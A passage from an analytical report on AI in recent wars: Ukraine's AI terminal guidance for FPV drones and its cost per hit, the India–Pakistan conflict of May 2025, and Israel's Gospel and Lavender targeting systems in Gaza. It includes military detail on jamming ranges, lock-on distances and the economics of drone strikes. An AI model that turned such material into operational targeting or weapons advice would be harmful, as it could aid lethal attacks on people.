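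Ukraine's monthly drone hits nearly doubled between January and June 2026, from 105,800 to 200,218, according to the Kyiv Independent (2026). Yet the ministry's list shows that drones caused 29,572 Russian casualties in January and 27,072 in June. More of the hits must have struck targets other than soldiers, and Russian troops had probably become harder to catch in groups. The defence minister had set a target of 50,000 verified Russian losses a month, but drones never caused more than 34,000 in a month. Still, by Syrskyi's figures, drones removed more men in January than the 22,000 Russia recruited.

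Ukraine also had to change its army to use the drones, as Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory would predict. It created drone assault companies in 2023 and a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in June 2024. OSW reports that Syrskyi initially blocked the new branch because he underestimated drones. A businessman with no military background before 2022 now commands the branch.

### Why a piloted drone misses

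Small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed in only 10 to 15 percent of missions, and even very skilled pilots succeed in 30 to 50 percent. These figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers.

Jamming is one reason FPV drones fail. An ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands back. Russian troops fit valuable vehicles with portable jammers that drown out the link within roughly 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses the drone on its final approach. Larger jammers cover wider areas, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones. OSW cites an estimate that jamming neutralised up to 75 percent of both sides' drones in 2024.

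A drone can lose its connection to the pilot even without jamming. High in the air, it has a clear line to the pilot's antenna, but a hill or a row of buildings can block the signal as the drone dives towards a truck, cutting off the video when the pilot needs it most.

The pilot must control the drone's tilt, turn and power by hand, often in bad weather and under threat of attack. CSIS reports that the signal can lag by two to three seconds. A truck moving at 40 km/h covers 22 metres in two seconds, so a pilot who aims at the truck on the screen will hit the road behind it.

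### How software takes over the last stretch

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone to the area and chooses the target, and a small computer on the drone flies the final approach. VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, also has a kind of cruise control that the pilot can switch on if the drone runs into jamming on the way. It holds height, speed and direction until the drone is out of the jammed area.

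A pilot who sees a truck can lock on to it with a single switch. In the version made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, a red square appears around the truck and the onboard software takes control. One algorithm follows the truck through the video while another flies the drone towards it, and a neural network keeps refining the truck's outline. The drone no longer needs the radio link, so a jammer or hill that cuts the signal can't stop it.

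Early guidance systems locked on to targets from about 300 metres, roughly the edge of a portable jammer's range, which left the pilot almost no margin. CSIS reports that the average lock-on distance in combat has since risen to 1 km, and to 2 km in ideal conditions.

CSIS's interviewees estimated the success rate at 70 to 80 percent with AI guidance and 10 to 20 percent without it. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on those numbers, but some of them sell the equipment, and the numbers come from interviews rather than a controlled trial. CSIS also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but its own ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times.

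Other evidence is less favorable to AI guidance. The makers of VGI-9 claim that it can strike vehicles moving at 80 km/h, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. OSW thought in October 2025 that the technology needed more work before wide use. According to Trench Art, however, AI guidance spread to FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

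### What one hit takes

If each drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number needed per hit is one divided by that chance. According to OSW, Ukraine contracted for 1.6 million drones in 2024 for 114 billion hryvnias, or about $1,700 each. This is an average over all types, and a basic FPV drone probably costs less. The example below uses the middle of each range of hit rates and adds $100 for the guidance module, the top of the $50 to $100 range that The Fourth Law gave CSIS.

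| | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit | Drones needed for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot | 15% | 6.7 | $11,300 | 15 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 40% | 2.5 | $4,250 | 5 |
| Terminal guidance | 75% | 1.3 | $2,400 | 2 |

AI guidance cuts the cost of a hit by almost four-fifths for an ordinary pilot, but by less than half for an expert. Its main benefit is therefore that the army can skip the long training needed to produce experts. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the guided systems in 30 minutes to a day, which helps a country short of soldiers.

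A hit does not always destroy the target, though. OSW cites estimates that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to do so. The guidance software steers for the vehicle as a whole, while a good pilot can aim for its weakest point. If guided drones needed twice as many hits as an expert pilot to disable a tank, each disabled tank would cost $4,800 with guidance and $4,250 with the expert, so guidance would no longer save money. Precise aim matters much less against trucks or infantry.

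Ukraine's army bought only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the total. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that it aimed to have AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense (2025)). Drones were already causing most Russian casualties by early 2025, so Ukraine must have relied mainly on human pilots and large numbers of drones until then. AI guidance has so far added to an advantage that Ukraine built largely without it.

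### No frontier model required

The guidance module is smaller than a bar of soap and contains a cheap chip, its software and often a camera. Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images, because a small model runs fast on a weak chip and engineers can retrain it quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. They also use a lot of open-source software for recognising objects and flying drones, and none of this requires a frontier model.

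Larger models could matter more in the next stage. Swarms, in which drones share information and divide up targets, were still limited to small experiments when CSIS published its study. In September 2026, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, concluded that AI could help a drone navigate under jamming but still could not fully replace the operator.

### What Russia copied

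Cheap drones are also easy for the enemy to make. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) argued that drones had given neither side a decisive edge because of a "two-sided cycle of innovation and emulation". Ukraine pioneered attacks with FPV racing drones, but the parts were commercial and no one could keep them from Russia, which soon used the same kind of drone against Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive.

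CNAS also argued that large numbers of small drones could not match artillery, but casualty figures since then cast doubt on that judgement. Its account of copying has held up much better. Ukraine had drones guided by fibre-optic cable in 2023 but set the idea aside to work on AI. These drones unwind a thin cable as they fly, so their signal cannot be jammed. Russia fielded its own in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025, when they helped to push Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine tested new ones only in March 2025. Russia's drones used an old technique from Soviet anti-tank missiles, which for some months worked better than Ukraine's more sophisticated AI guidance.

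Russia has also developed drones with AI guidance. Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024. In June 2024, Russian developers presented the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator chooses, and in May 2025 they announced serial production, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. CSIS suggests that Ukraine can protect its lead by encrypting its software, since rivals can copy hardware within weeks. Encryption stops Russia from stealing the software, but Russia can still write its own.

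Both sides kept adapting through 2026. The Ukrainian FP-1 drone, a mainstay of the strikes deep inside Russia, suffered a long and steep decline in effectiveness before showing signs of recovery in June, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate despite Ukrainian jamming, as Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports. Russia also sent faster, jet-powered drones against Ukraine. Drapatyi said in December that his forces were shooting down 80 percent of them, but described the remaining 20 percent as "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

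Russia's copying of Ukraine's drones does not necessarily restore its advantage, because Ukraine mostly needs to hold ground while Russia needs to take it. When both armies can see and strike anything that moves near the front, the attacker suffers more. OSW cites Ukrainian military sources who think that about a dozen operators with enough drones can defend several kilometres of front, which once took dozens of soldiers in trenches. The same effect hurt Ukraine when it attacked in 2023. Drones have helped the weaker side in this war chiefly because it was defending, so a middle state that wanted to conquer a neighbour should not expect the same benefit.

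Russia can also use drones to attack Ukraine's supply lines. ISW found that in 2025 Russian drones struck Ukrainian vehicles daily on a road near the city of Pokrovsk, and soldiers had to carry supplies on foot.

### Chinese parts and an American satellite network

Ukraine makes most of its drones but imports most of their parts. China supplies motors, batteries, cameras, antennas and electronics, as well as about 90 percent of the fibre-optic cable on the market. It also made 98 percent of the finished drones under 7 kg that Ukraine imported in 2024, nearly 600,000 of them. CSIS cites a claim that Ukrainian industry produced 96.2 percent of the drones Ukraine's forces used that year, but that figure probably excludes these imports.

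A Chinese embargo could therefore do great damage, but it would be hard to enforce. Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had stopped deliveries, yet OSW found no sign of this in the customs data. Many parts arrive through other countries, and Polish drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. OSW concludes that a ban aimed at Ukraine alone would have little effect and that a worldwide ban is unlikely.

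Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is harder to replace. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones packed with explosives were heading for Russian warships in Crimea when they lost their connection and washed ashore. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there, and that he had refused an emergency request to switch it on because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account, and Gupta (2026) follows the corrected version in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*.

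The difference matters because an army can plan around a known gap in coverage far more easily than around a supplier who cuts service during an attack. In either version, a private citizen abroad decided how far a Ukrainian operation could go. Russia also used the network. From January 2026, Russian developers fitted Starlink terminals to their drones at scale, which extended the drones' range and threatened Ukrainian supply lines, according to ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*.

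Onboard software can reduce this dependence. Some of Ukraine's long-range drones find their way without satellite navigation by comparing camera images with stored satellite images and terrain data. Terminal guidance covers only roughly the last kilometre, so it cannot guide a boat across a sea to its target.

### Footage that allies want

The war has also given Ukraine a huge record of real combat, which richer countries lack. Its drone footage amounted to 228 years of video in 2024, according to Forces News. A Ministry of Defence team has labelled images of Russian equipment in different seasons, under camouflage and at different resolutions, which developers need to train target-recognition software. Powers reports that Britain has signed a deal for access to battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms.

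Ukraine can sell the use of its footage without handing over the whole collection, because the ministry lets approved companies train their models on selected footage inside its own protected system. However, the data's bargaining value depends on Ukraine continuing to collect it. When a new type of Russian drone appears, the team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies aircraft by their sound, needs about a week of recordings to retrain its software. Footage from 2024 will lose value as equipment and tactics change, and an ally that has trained a good model has less need for further access. The data is also worth most to countries that expect to face Russian equipment.

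Ukraine has greatly narrowed the gap with Russia in the land war on its own territory, mainly through cheap piloted drones, foreign money and a willingness to reorganise. AI guidance is making a growing contribution. Ukraine has not shown that it could match Russia in an offensive war, and it is as far behind the United States and China in frontier AI as before. Because Russia is also the neighbour that threatens Ukraine, the answer to the second question is largely the same. Russia copies Ukraine's advances, so Ukraine must keep improving to preserve its gains.

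## India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed rivals, fought each other for four days in May 2025. Both had already bought or built drones, long-range missiles and linked air defences, whereas Ukraine built its drone force during a long war. Turkey's drones had mostly faced weaker opponents. India's most important drones were Israeli designs, and Pakistan used Turkish drones along with Chinese fighters and missiles.

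### Four days of fighting

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of organising the attack. Pakistan denied it and called the attack a false flag operation, according to *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), a paper from the British think tank BASIC.

The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs the fighting from official briefings, satellite images and photographs of debris. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups. The Indian army used guided artillery shells and drones against seven sites close to Indian-administered Kashmir. India hit the other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, deep inside Pakistan's Punjab province, with longer-range weapons. It did not attack Pakistan's armed forces that night, but within hours Pakistan had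 shot down several Indian fighters. The Carnegie Endowment's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025), which uses India's name for the operation, cites accounts that at least 125 jets from both sides were in the air. Yet the Stimson paper found no evidence that any crewed aircraft crossed the border during the four days.

The next night Pakistan sent waves of drones into India. India replied on the morning of 8 May with Israeli Harpy and Harop loitering munitions aimed at Pakistani air defences. The Harpy homes in on a radar's signal, and the newer Harop can also search for and identify targets. Both sides attacked again the following night.

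The fighting escalated on the night of 9 May. India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases and radar sites, including Nur Khan air base, where the explosions woke people in the capital, Islamabad. Pakistan used larger attack drones and short-range ballistic missiles. The United States pressed both sides to stop, and a ceasefire began on 10 May. Fewer than 200 people seem to have died, many and perhaps most of them from shelling and gunfire along the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir.

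### Claims and evidence

The table sets the two governments' accounts beside the evidence that the Stimson paper assembled.

| | India's account | Pakistan's account | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian strikes, 7 May | Killed over 100 terrorists | Killed 40 civilians | Few militants were probably there, since Pakistan expected an attack |
| Air battle, 7 May | No confirmation of losses at the time | Shot down six Indian jets | Pakistan brought down up to four |
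| Pakistani drone raids, 7–9 May | Several hundred drones, little damage | Denied attacking before the last night | The raids took place and did little damage; their size is uncertain |
| Indian strikes, 10 May | Hit eleven military sites | Successfully defended Rafiqui air base | Satellite images confirm damage at most of the air bases, but not at Rafiqui |
| Pakistani strikes, 10 May | Limited damage at four sites | Major damage at 15 air bases | No visible sign of serious damage |

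India's government was slow to admit that it had lost jets. Four days after the ceasefire, its Press Information Bureau stated in *Operation SINDOOR* (2025) that all strikes took place "without loss of Indian assets". Officials later acknowledged "initial losses" without giving a number. A study by a Swiss military history centre, summarised in Theatrum Belli's *Guerre indo-pakistanaise*, concluded that Pakistan shot down at least one French-made Rafale, one Mirage 2000 and one Russian-made jet.

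India's claims about Pakistani losses are also hard to confirm. The Carnegie Endowment article reports as fact that India shot down at least five jets and an early-warning aircraft, which carries a large radar and directs other aircraft. The Swiss study treats the loss of the early-warning aircraft as an Indian claim. The Stimson paper calls India's early claims of this kind plausible but unsupported.

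The most widely quoted drone figure comes from an Indian military briefing on 9 May, where an air force officer said that Pakistan had sent "approximately 300 to 400 drones" at 36 locations the night before (Embassy of India in Rabat, *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR (May 09, 2025)*). She said that early examination of the wreckage suggested they were Turkish Songar drones. The Swiss study gives more than 300 drones for the first wave, 600 for the second and over a thousand for the whole conflict, while the Carnegie Endowment article says that Pakistan launched over 600 at one point. Videos show Indian guns and missiles firing on both nights, so the raids were real, but the drone numbers seem to rest largely on Indian counts. The numbers also make the raids look more dangerous than they were, since Indian press reports described most of the aircraft as basic, poor-quality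 drones.

### How India stopped the drones

Pakistan probably sent so many simple drones as decoys, to make Indian radars reveal their positions as Armenia's had in 2020. India's defences were much better connected than Armenia's. The army's Akashteer system joins its guns and missile batteries into one network and links them to the air force's command system, which combines data from many radars and other sensors. A battery can use this data to track incoming targets and keep its own radar off until it needs to fire. According to the Swiss study, this arrangement allowed India to intercept most of the drones and missiles while keeping its radars hard to locate.

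Some of the most useful weapons were old anti-aircraft guns that the army had long wanted to replace. It had given them new sights, motors and shells that burst in the air, which made them a cheap defence against small drones. According to Rana (2026), in *Explained*, attack drones can cost a few hundred thousand rupees each (a few thousand dollars), while the interceptor missiles built to stop aircraft cost tens of millions of rupees, a mismatch the US Navy also faced in the Red Sea.

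*Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026) is more critical. It says that gaps in training and the number of drones made it hard for India to assign the right weapon to each target, and it quotes an Indian colonel who complained of persistent data delays. This criticism is consistent with the evidence that Pakistan's drones did little damage, because a network that coped with several hundred basic drones might still struggle against as many well-armed ones.

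### Did drones decide anything?

Pakistan's drones achieved very little. The largest type investigators identified in India, the Turkish-designed Yiha-III, carried a warhead at most a tenth the size of those on India's main cruise missiles. Even a direct hit might not show up in a satellite photograph, so some damage may have gone unnoticed, but India could not have hidden serious damage to its bases.

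India's drones contributed more. The Diplomat's *The First India-Pakistan Drone War* (2025) lists at least six types, among them the Indian Nagastra-1 and the Polish Warmate, but the Israeli Harpy and Harop were the ones that attacked air defences. They probably destroyed or damaged some Pakistani radars. India claimed to have put one out of action in Lahore, and Pakistan admitted to "partial damage" and four injured soldiers in an attack that morning. If Pakistani crews also kept their radars off to avoid attracting a Harpy, as the Stimson paper suggests they may have, that helped India nearly as much as destroying the radars would have.

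Missiles did the visible damage on 10 May. The most important was BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile developed by India and Russia, which costs almost $5 million. The Carnegie Endowment article reports that India needed fewer than fifty weapons to achieve its aims, presumably not counting drones and artillery. Fifty missiles at the BrahMos price would cost almost $250 million, and India's missiles did far more visible harm than a thousand Pakistani drones. Missiles had also reached their targets on 7 May, before any Harop drone had attacked a radar. Drones may have made the later strikes easier and safer, but India could evidently have hit most of the targets without them.

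India acquired the Harpy in the late 1990s and the Harop in 2009, so its most effective drones predated the recent advances in AI, and their supplier had no part in those advances. An article in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, argued two months after the ceasefire that drone warfare in both countries was still at an early stage.

### Chinese weapons and Chinese data

Pakistan's best result came in the air battle of 7 May, and Chinese weapons contributed much to it. Its J-10 fighters carried Chinese PL-15 air-to-air missiles, which have a range of about 200 km, and it also had Chinese HQ-9 ground-based missiles. Debris found in India proves that Pakistan fired PL-15s, and an American official told Reuters that J-10s had brought down Indian aircraft. A retired Indian general thought HQ-9s were more likely responsible. The Stimson paper does not rule out that Indian forces hit one of their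 own jets.

India's orders may have made things worse. To keep the conflict limited, India chose not to attack Pakistani military targets on the first night, so its jets flew within reach of intact air defences.

Pakistan also seems to have combined its sensors well, feeding data from ground radars and early-warning aircraft to its fighters. Lalwani and colleagues write that China added satellite intelligence and help with targeting and data processing. India's deputy army chief said publicly that Pakistan "was getting live inputs from China". Indian officers have a reason to stress China's help, since it makes losing jets to Pakistan less embarrassing. Outsiders cannot see how much the data contributed, though nobody disputes that China supplied weapons. Indian defence industry figures complained to Lalwani and colleagues that Russia had never given India comparable support with battle networks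 and data links.

Observers disagree about who won. The Carnegie Endowment article credits India with "complete military dominance", while Small Wars Journal's *Airpower Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) praises Pakistan's sophisticated response and its Chinese-made defences. According to The Wire, the Swiss study concludes that Pakistan won the first night but India had clear air superiority by the end. This account fits the physical evidence best. Lalwani and colleagues judge that India may have come out ahead overall but let Pakistan fight it to a perceived draw.

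### What the Indian army's AI did

In October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had run the Indian army's information systems during the conflict, told reporters how the army had used AI. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* reports that the army trained its software on 26 years of data about Pakistani military movements and combined this with live information to predict where a gun or missile unit would be along the border. Sahni put the accuracy at 94 percent. The army used 23 applications, including one that forecast wind and weather 48 hours ahead to help long-range artillery aim. Sahni said people still made the decisions to fire.

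The 94 percent figure means little unless we know what the army counted. If 60 of 1,000 possible firing positions held a gun, a program that labeled every position empty would be right 94 percent of the time without finding a gun. Sahni did not give the useful measures, which are how many of the real guns the software found and how many of its predictions were wrong.

The method is plausible along the Line of Control, where both armies have fired from much the same positions for decades. It could not have made much difference to the most politically important strikes, for which India needed accurate missiles but did not need AI to find the targets. Muridke and Bahawalpur had been associated with militant groups for decades, and air bases are in fixed locations.

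Sahni also said the tools were meant for all of India's borders and not for one country, according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025). The border with China would be a harder test because India has stationed many more troops there only since 2020, so its army probably has a shorter record of Chinese movements to learn from.

### The code that France kept

India's experience with the Rafale shows how a foreign supplier can limit what a buyer can do with a weapon without cutting off supply. Before a fighter can fire a new missile, its mission computer must have data on how the missile flies, and its radar must pass on the target's position. Engineers need the source code, the program in the form people write and edit, to add the missile. Gupta recounts that France withheld the source code for the Rafale's radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment. India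 therefore needs French permission for any substantial change, even to fit its own weapons.

India can fly its Rafales and fire the missiles France has fitted without the jet's source code, but lacking the code limits its ability to adapt them. If Indian engineers used recordings from May 2025 to write better software for recognising Chinese radar signals, they would probably need French approval to install it, and the French would set the price and the timetable.

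India benefited from being able to fit the BrahMos missile to its Russian-designed Su-30 fighters itself. It began the work in 2013. According to the Carnegie Endowment article, Russia offered to do the job for about 13 billion rupees, and India did it at home for 800 million. India carried out the first test four years later and modified forty jets. BrahMos became its most effective weapon against Pakistan in May 2025.

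India also failed to put the European Meteor missile on its home-built Tejas fighter. The missile's maker, MBDA, insisted that the jet use an Indian or European radar because the work would involve sharing sensitive details. India chose an Israeli radar in 2018, and the project collapsed. Buying from several suppliers makes a country less dependent on any one of them, but the suppliers may refuse to let their products work together.

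Gupta argues that AI targeting systems create the same dependence at every layer, from the chips to the model. An open-weight model would reduce this dependence, since the buyer could retrain it without anyone's permission. The buyer would still need the aircraft maker's consent to connect it to a foreign jet's radar.

### What India bought next

Days after the ceasefire, India's defence ministry approved emergency purchases of up to 400 billion rupees (about $4.8 billion) to replenish stocks of all kinds. Emergency rules let the armed forces buy systems worth up to 3 billion rupees without the normal process, which can take more than a decade. The rules also require delivery within a year. They suit drones, which are cheap and quickly become outdated.

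Forecasts of India's drone spending have grown quickly. In May 2025 Smit Shah of the Drone Federation India, an industry body, expected India to spend up to $470 million on drones over the next one to two years, about three times the earlier level, according to Onmanorama (2025). By June 2026 he expected the next round of orders for tactical drones to exceed 200 billion rupees (more than $2 billion), up from about 30 billion in the previous round. The New Indian Express' *Record USD 2 billion drone procurement to boost defence preparedness planned* (2026) adds that deliveries would take 18 to 24 months. A report cited in IANS's *Drones, indigenisation, increasing capex drive multi‑year boom in India’s defence sector* (2026) puts the total at 120 to 140 billion rupees. Shah represents the companies that would fill the orders, so the lower figure may be more reliable.

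Even the higher sum would not buy India drones in anything like Ukraine's numbers. At the roughly $1,700 that Ukraine paid per drone in 2024, $2 billion would buy about 1.2 million drones, or six weeks of Ukraine's output at the rate Zelensky claimed in July 2026. India will probably get far fewer, because many of the drones it wants are larger and more expensive. *MoD Seeks 2,715 Logistic Drones for Indian Army Border Operations* (Kumar, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the ministry asked companies for information on 2,715 cargo drones to supply troops at high altitude. This early step does not commit the ministry to buying any.

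The air force needs fighters as well as drones. Rana reports that it has 29 fighter squadrons instead of the 42.5 it is supposed to have. In September 2026 it published a roadmap telling Indian companies which drone technologies it wants, including engines, sensors, communication links and autonomy, all of which India has long relied on imports for. India's own large surveillance drone, TAPAS, reached 28,000 feet and flew for 18 hours, short of the required 30,000 feet and 24 hours, and the government downgraded the project in January 2024. India has ordered 31 American MQ-9B drones instead, but doesn't expect the first until 2029.

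India has banned imports of finished drones since 2021 and now has more than 600 makers of drones and components. The government's production subsidy was small, at 1.2 billion rupees (about $14 million) over three years. *Geopolitics created the urgency* (CNA, November 2026) reported experts' warnings that imported components and unpredictable military orders could hold the industry back. If the components come from China, India would depend on a likely enemy for the weapons it needs against both China and Pakistan.

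India is also spending on the networks that find targets. Lalwani and colleagues report that it sped up a $3.2 billion programme for 52 military satellites and is fitting out six early-warning aircraft, two areas where it felt Pakistan's advantage. In October 2025 the Indian army expected to have its own language model for military use within about six months. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that India's computing base remains largely foreign, and that even the supercomputer an Emirati company agreed in 2026 to build there will use American chips.

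The Carnegie Endowment article mentions reports that Pakistan also wants forty Chinese J-35 stealth fighters, along with new Chinese air defences and early-warning aircraft. Pakistan probably told China what it had learned about Indian weapons. India's BrahMos missile could reach bases across Pakistan, but its range of under 500 km is too short to threaten China's industrial heartland, and it costs too much to fire in the numbers needed to threaten many of the fortified positions in Tibet.

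India gained some advantage over Pakistan by showing that it could hit Pakistani bases and stop most of Pakistan's return fire. This advantage came mainly from missiles and linked air defences, and Chinese help for Pakistan may erode it. India gained no advantage over China, which learned about India's weapons without fighting and can strengthen Pakistan faster than India can buy drones.

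## Israel's AI targeting and its foreign suppliers

Israel's army has used AI to propose buildings to bomb and, according to some of its own intelligence officers, people to kill. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. Israel then bombed Gaza at a rate it had never reached before. Anthony King, a professor of defence studies, thought the bombing campaign might be the first time an army had used AI-generated targets on a large scale (quoted in Brumfiel, 2023, *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*).

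### From surveillance data to a target

The military calls one of its systems Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel". Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, developed it, and the army first used it in a short war in Gaza in May 2021. Tal Mimran, a lecturer who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government, told Brumfiel that other programs gather and classify intelligence before the Gospel recommends a target, such as a rocket launcher or a command post, to a human analyst.

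The exact inputs are secret, but Blaise Misztal, whose American institute promotes military cooperation with Israel, thinks they include phone messages, satellite images, drone footage and seismic sensor readings. If the analyst accepts a recommendation, the targets division can send it to the air force, the navy or a ground commander, who receives it through an app on a military smartphone.

Most of what outsiders know about the Lavender program comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. AI Incident Database's *'Lavender'* (2024) reproduces the article. The officers said the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

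Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred the program's likely method from a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200. Analysts give the program records of people they already believe to be militants. It finds what those records have in common, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded the unit, suggests what might raise a score, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target.

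Specialists call this positive-unlabelled learning. Its weakness is that the program has examples of militants but no confirmed civilians to compare them with. A man who keeps changing phones may be hiding from Israel, or he may have lost his phone in an airstrike. The Gospel had a related fault in 2021. Misztal's institute found that analysts had not saved the candidates they rejected, so the software had many examples of targets but few of things that only looked like targets.

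Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracks phones and alerts officers when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch has confirmed that the military has such a tool, and warns that phone data cannot locate a person precisely enough for a strike, especially in a war that has wrecked the phone network.

### How many targets, and how long on each

+972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, as saying that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new AI-based targets division produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. That would be a 730-fold increase. Mimran's estimate is far lower, at 50 to 120 times. He thinks that 20 officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and that the AI systems can suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days. According to Brumfiel, about 200 of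 the targets in the 2021 war came from the Gospel, which supports Mimran's estimate. Kochavi may have been counting everything the division produced, or only its best days.

The number of strikes rose much less than the number of suggestions. The totals below come from +972 Magazine, which relied largely on the military's own figures.

| Israeli operation in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Targets per day |
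|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021, first use of the Gospel | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Israel struck fewer targets a day in 2021, when it used the Gospel targeting system, than in 2012, when it did not. The rate tripled in 2023, but Israel had also widened the range of targets it was willing to hit. In the first five days of the war, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the army calls power targets, mainly residential towers and public buildings. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the army bombs these to make civilians put pressure on Hamas, while the air force said each contained a legitimate military target.

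The officers said that in earlier wars the air force ran out of targets of military value, after three weeks in 2014 and after 10 days in 2021. Software that keeps suggesting targets would remove that limit, but so would looser targeting rules, and the strike figures cannot show which did more. Nor do they measure damage to Hamas. Two weeks into the war, the Israeli commentator Avi Issacharoff wrote that Hamas's armed wing did not appear to have suffered significant harm.

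About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged that it had marked about 90 percent of them correctly. The army then let officers treat the program's results almost as orders. One said he spent 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to make sure the target was a man. At its peak the program had marked 37,000 people. Two of the officers said the army would accept the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant.

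At 20 seconds a name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 90 percent accuracy figure held, 3,700 of those people belonged to neither Hamas nor Islamic Jihad. The true number was probably higher. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, so even if the list included every member, at least 7,000 people on it, or 19 percent, were not in Hamas. Some of them may have been Islamic Jihad fighters. But the officers also said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it was short of targets, and a sample checked at one threshold gives little information about the errors at a lower one.

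The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a database that organises existing intelligence and says nobody can become a target based on it alone. It says an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander then assesses the likely harm to civilians before deciding whether to strike. According to a second entry in the AI Incident Database, the military also told the Guardian in April 2024 that it had no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

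Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts partly agree, since both put a person between the software and the strike. Both could also be accurate where they differ, because the IDF describes its rules, the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war, and an army in a hurry can ignore its own rules. The IDF's claim that no system predicts who is a militant is much harder to accept, because in a 2023 presentation the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a program for "finding new terrorists" that rates people by their likeness to known ones. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, although it could not document when and where the army used it.

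### Why few armies could copy it

A TB2 drone works against almost any enemy with weak air defences, but a country that obtained Lavender's code would still need records of the people it wanted to score. Israel had gathered such records on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents through years of surveillance, helped by its control over much of life in the territory.

According to Lawfare, Israel's Unit 8200 began storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in 2022 because it had concluded that its own servers could not hold an entire population's calls. By July 2025, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands.

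Organisationally, Israel is close to a model case for Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory. It set up its targets division in 2019, four years before the war, and staffed it with hundreds of officers and soldiers. Sariel, who had argued in print that human analysts were a bottleneck, rose to command the unit that builds the software.

The theory covers data less fully. A government can find money in a year and reorganise an army in five, but it cannot quickly acquire decades of records about an enemy. India has similar records in its 26 years of data on Pakistani movements, and Ukraine has its drone footage. Many middle states have no comparable data on any opponent.

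Robert Ashley, a former head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, expects this kind of software to spread anyway. He told Brumfiel that commercial image-recognition programs can be set to look for a tank or an anti-aircraft gun. He is probably right about tanks, which look much the same everywhere, but members of an armed group look like their neighbours, so finding them takes phone records, informers and people who speak the language.

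Even Israel's data and software had limits. Unit 8200 had its scoring program by 2021 and its store of phone calls by 2022, but Hamas still surprised the country in October 2023.

### The June 2025 war with Iran

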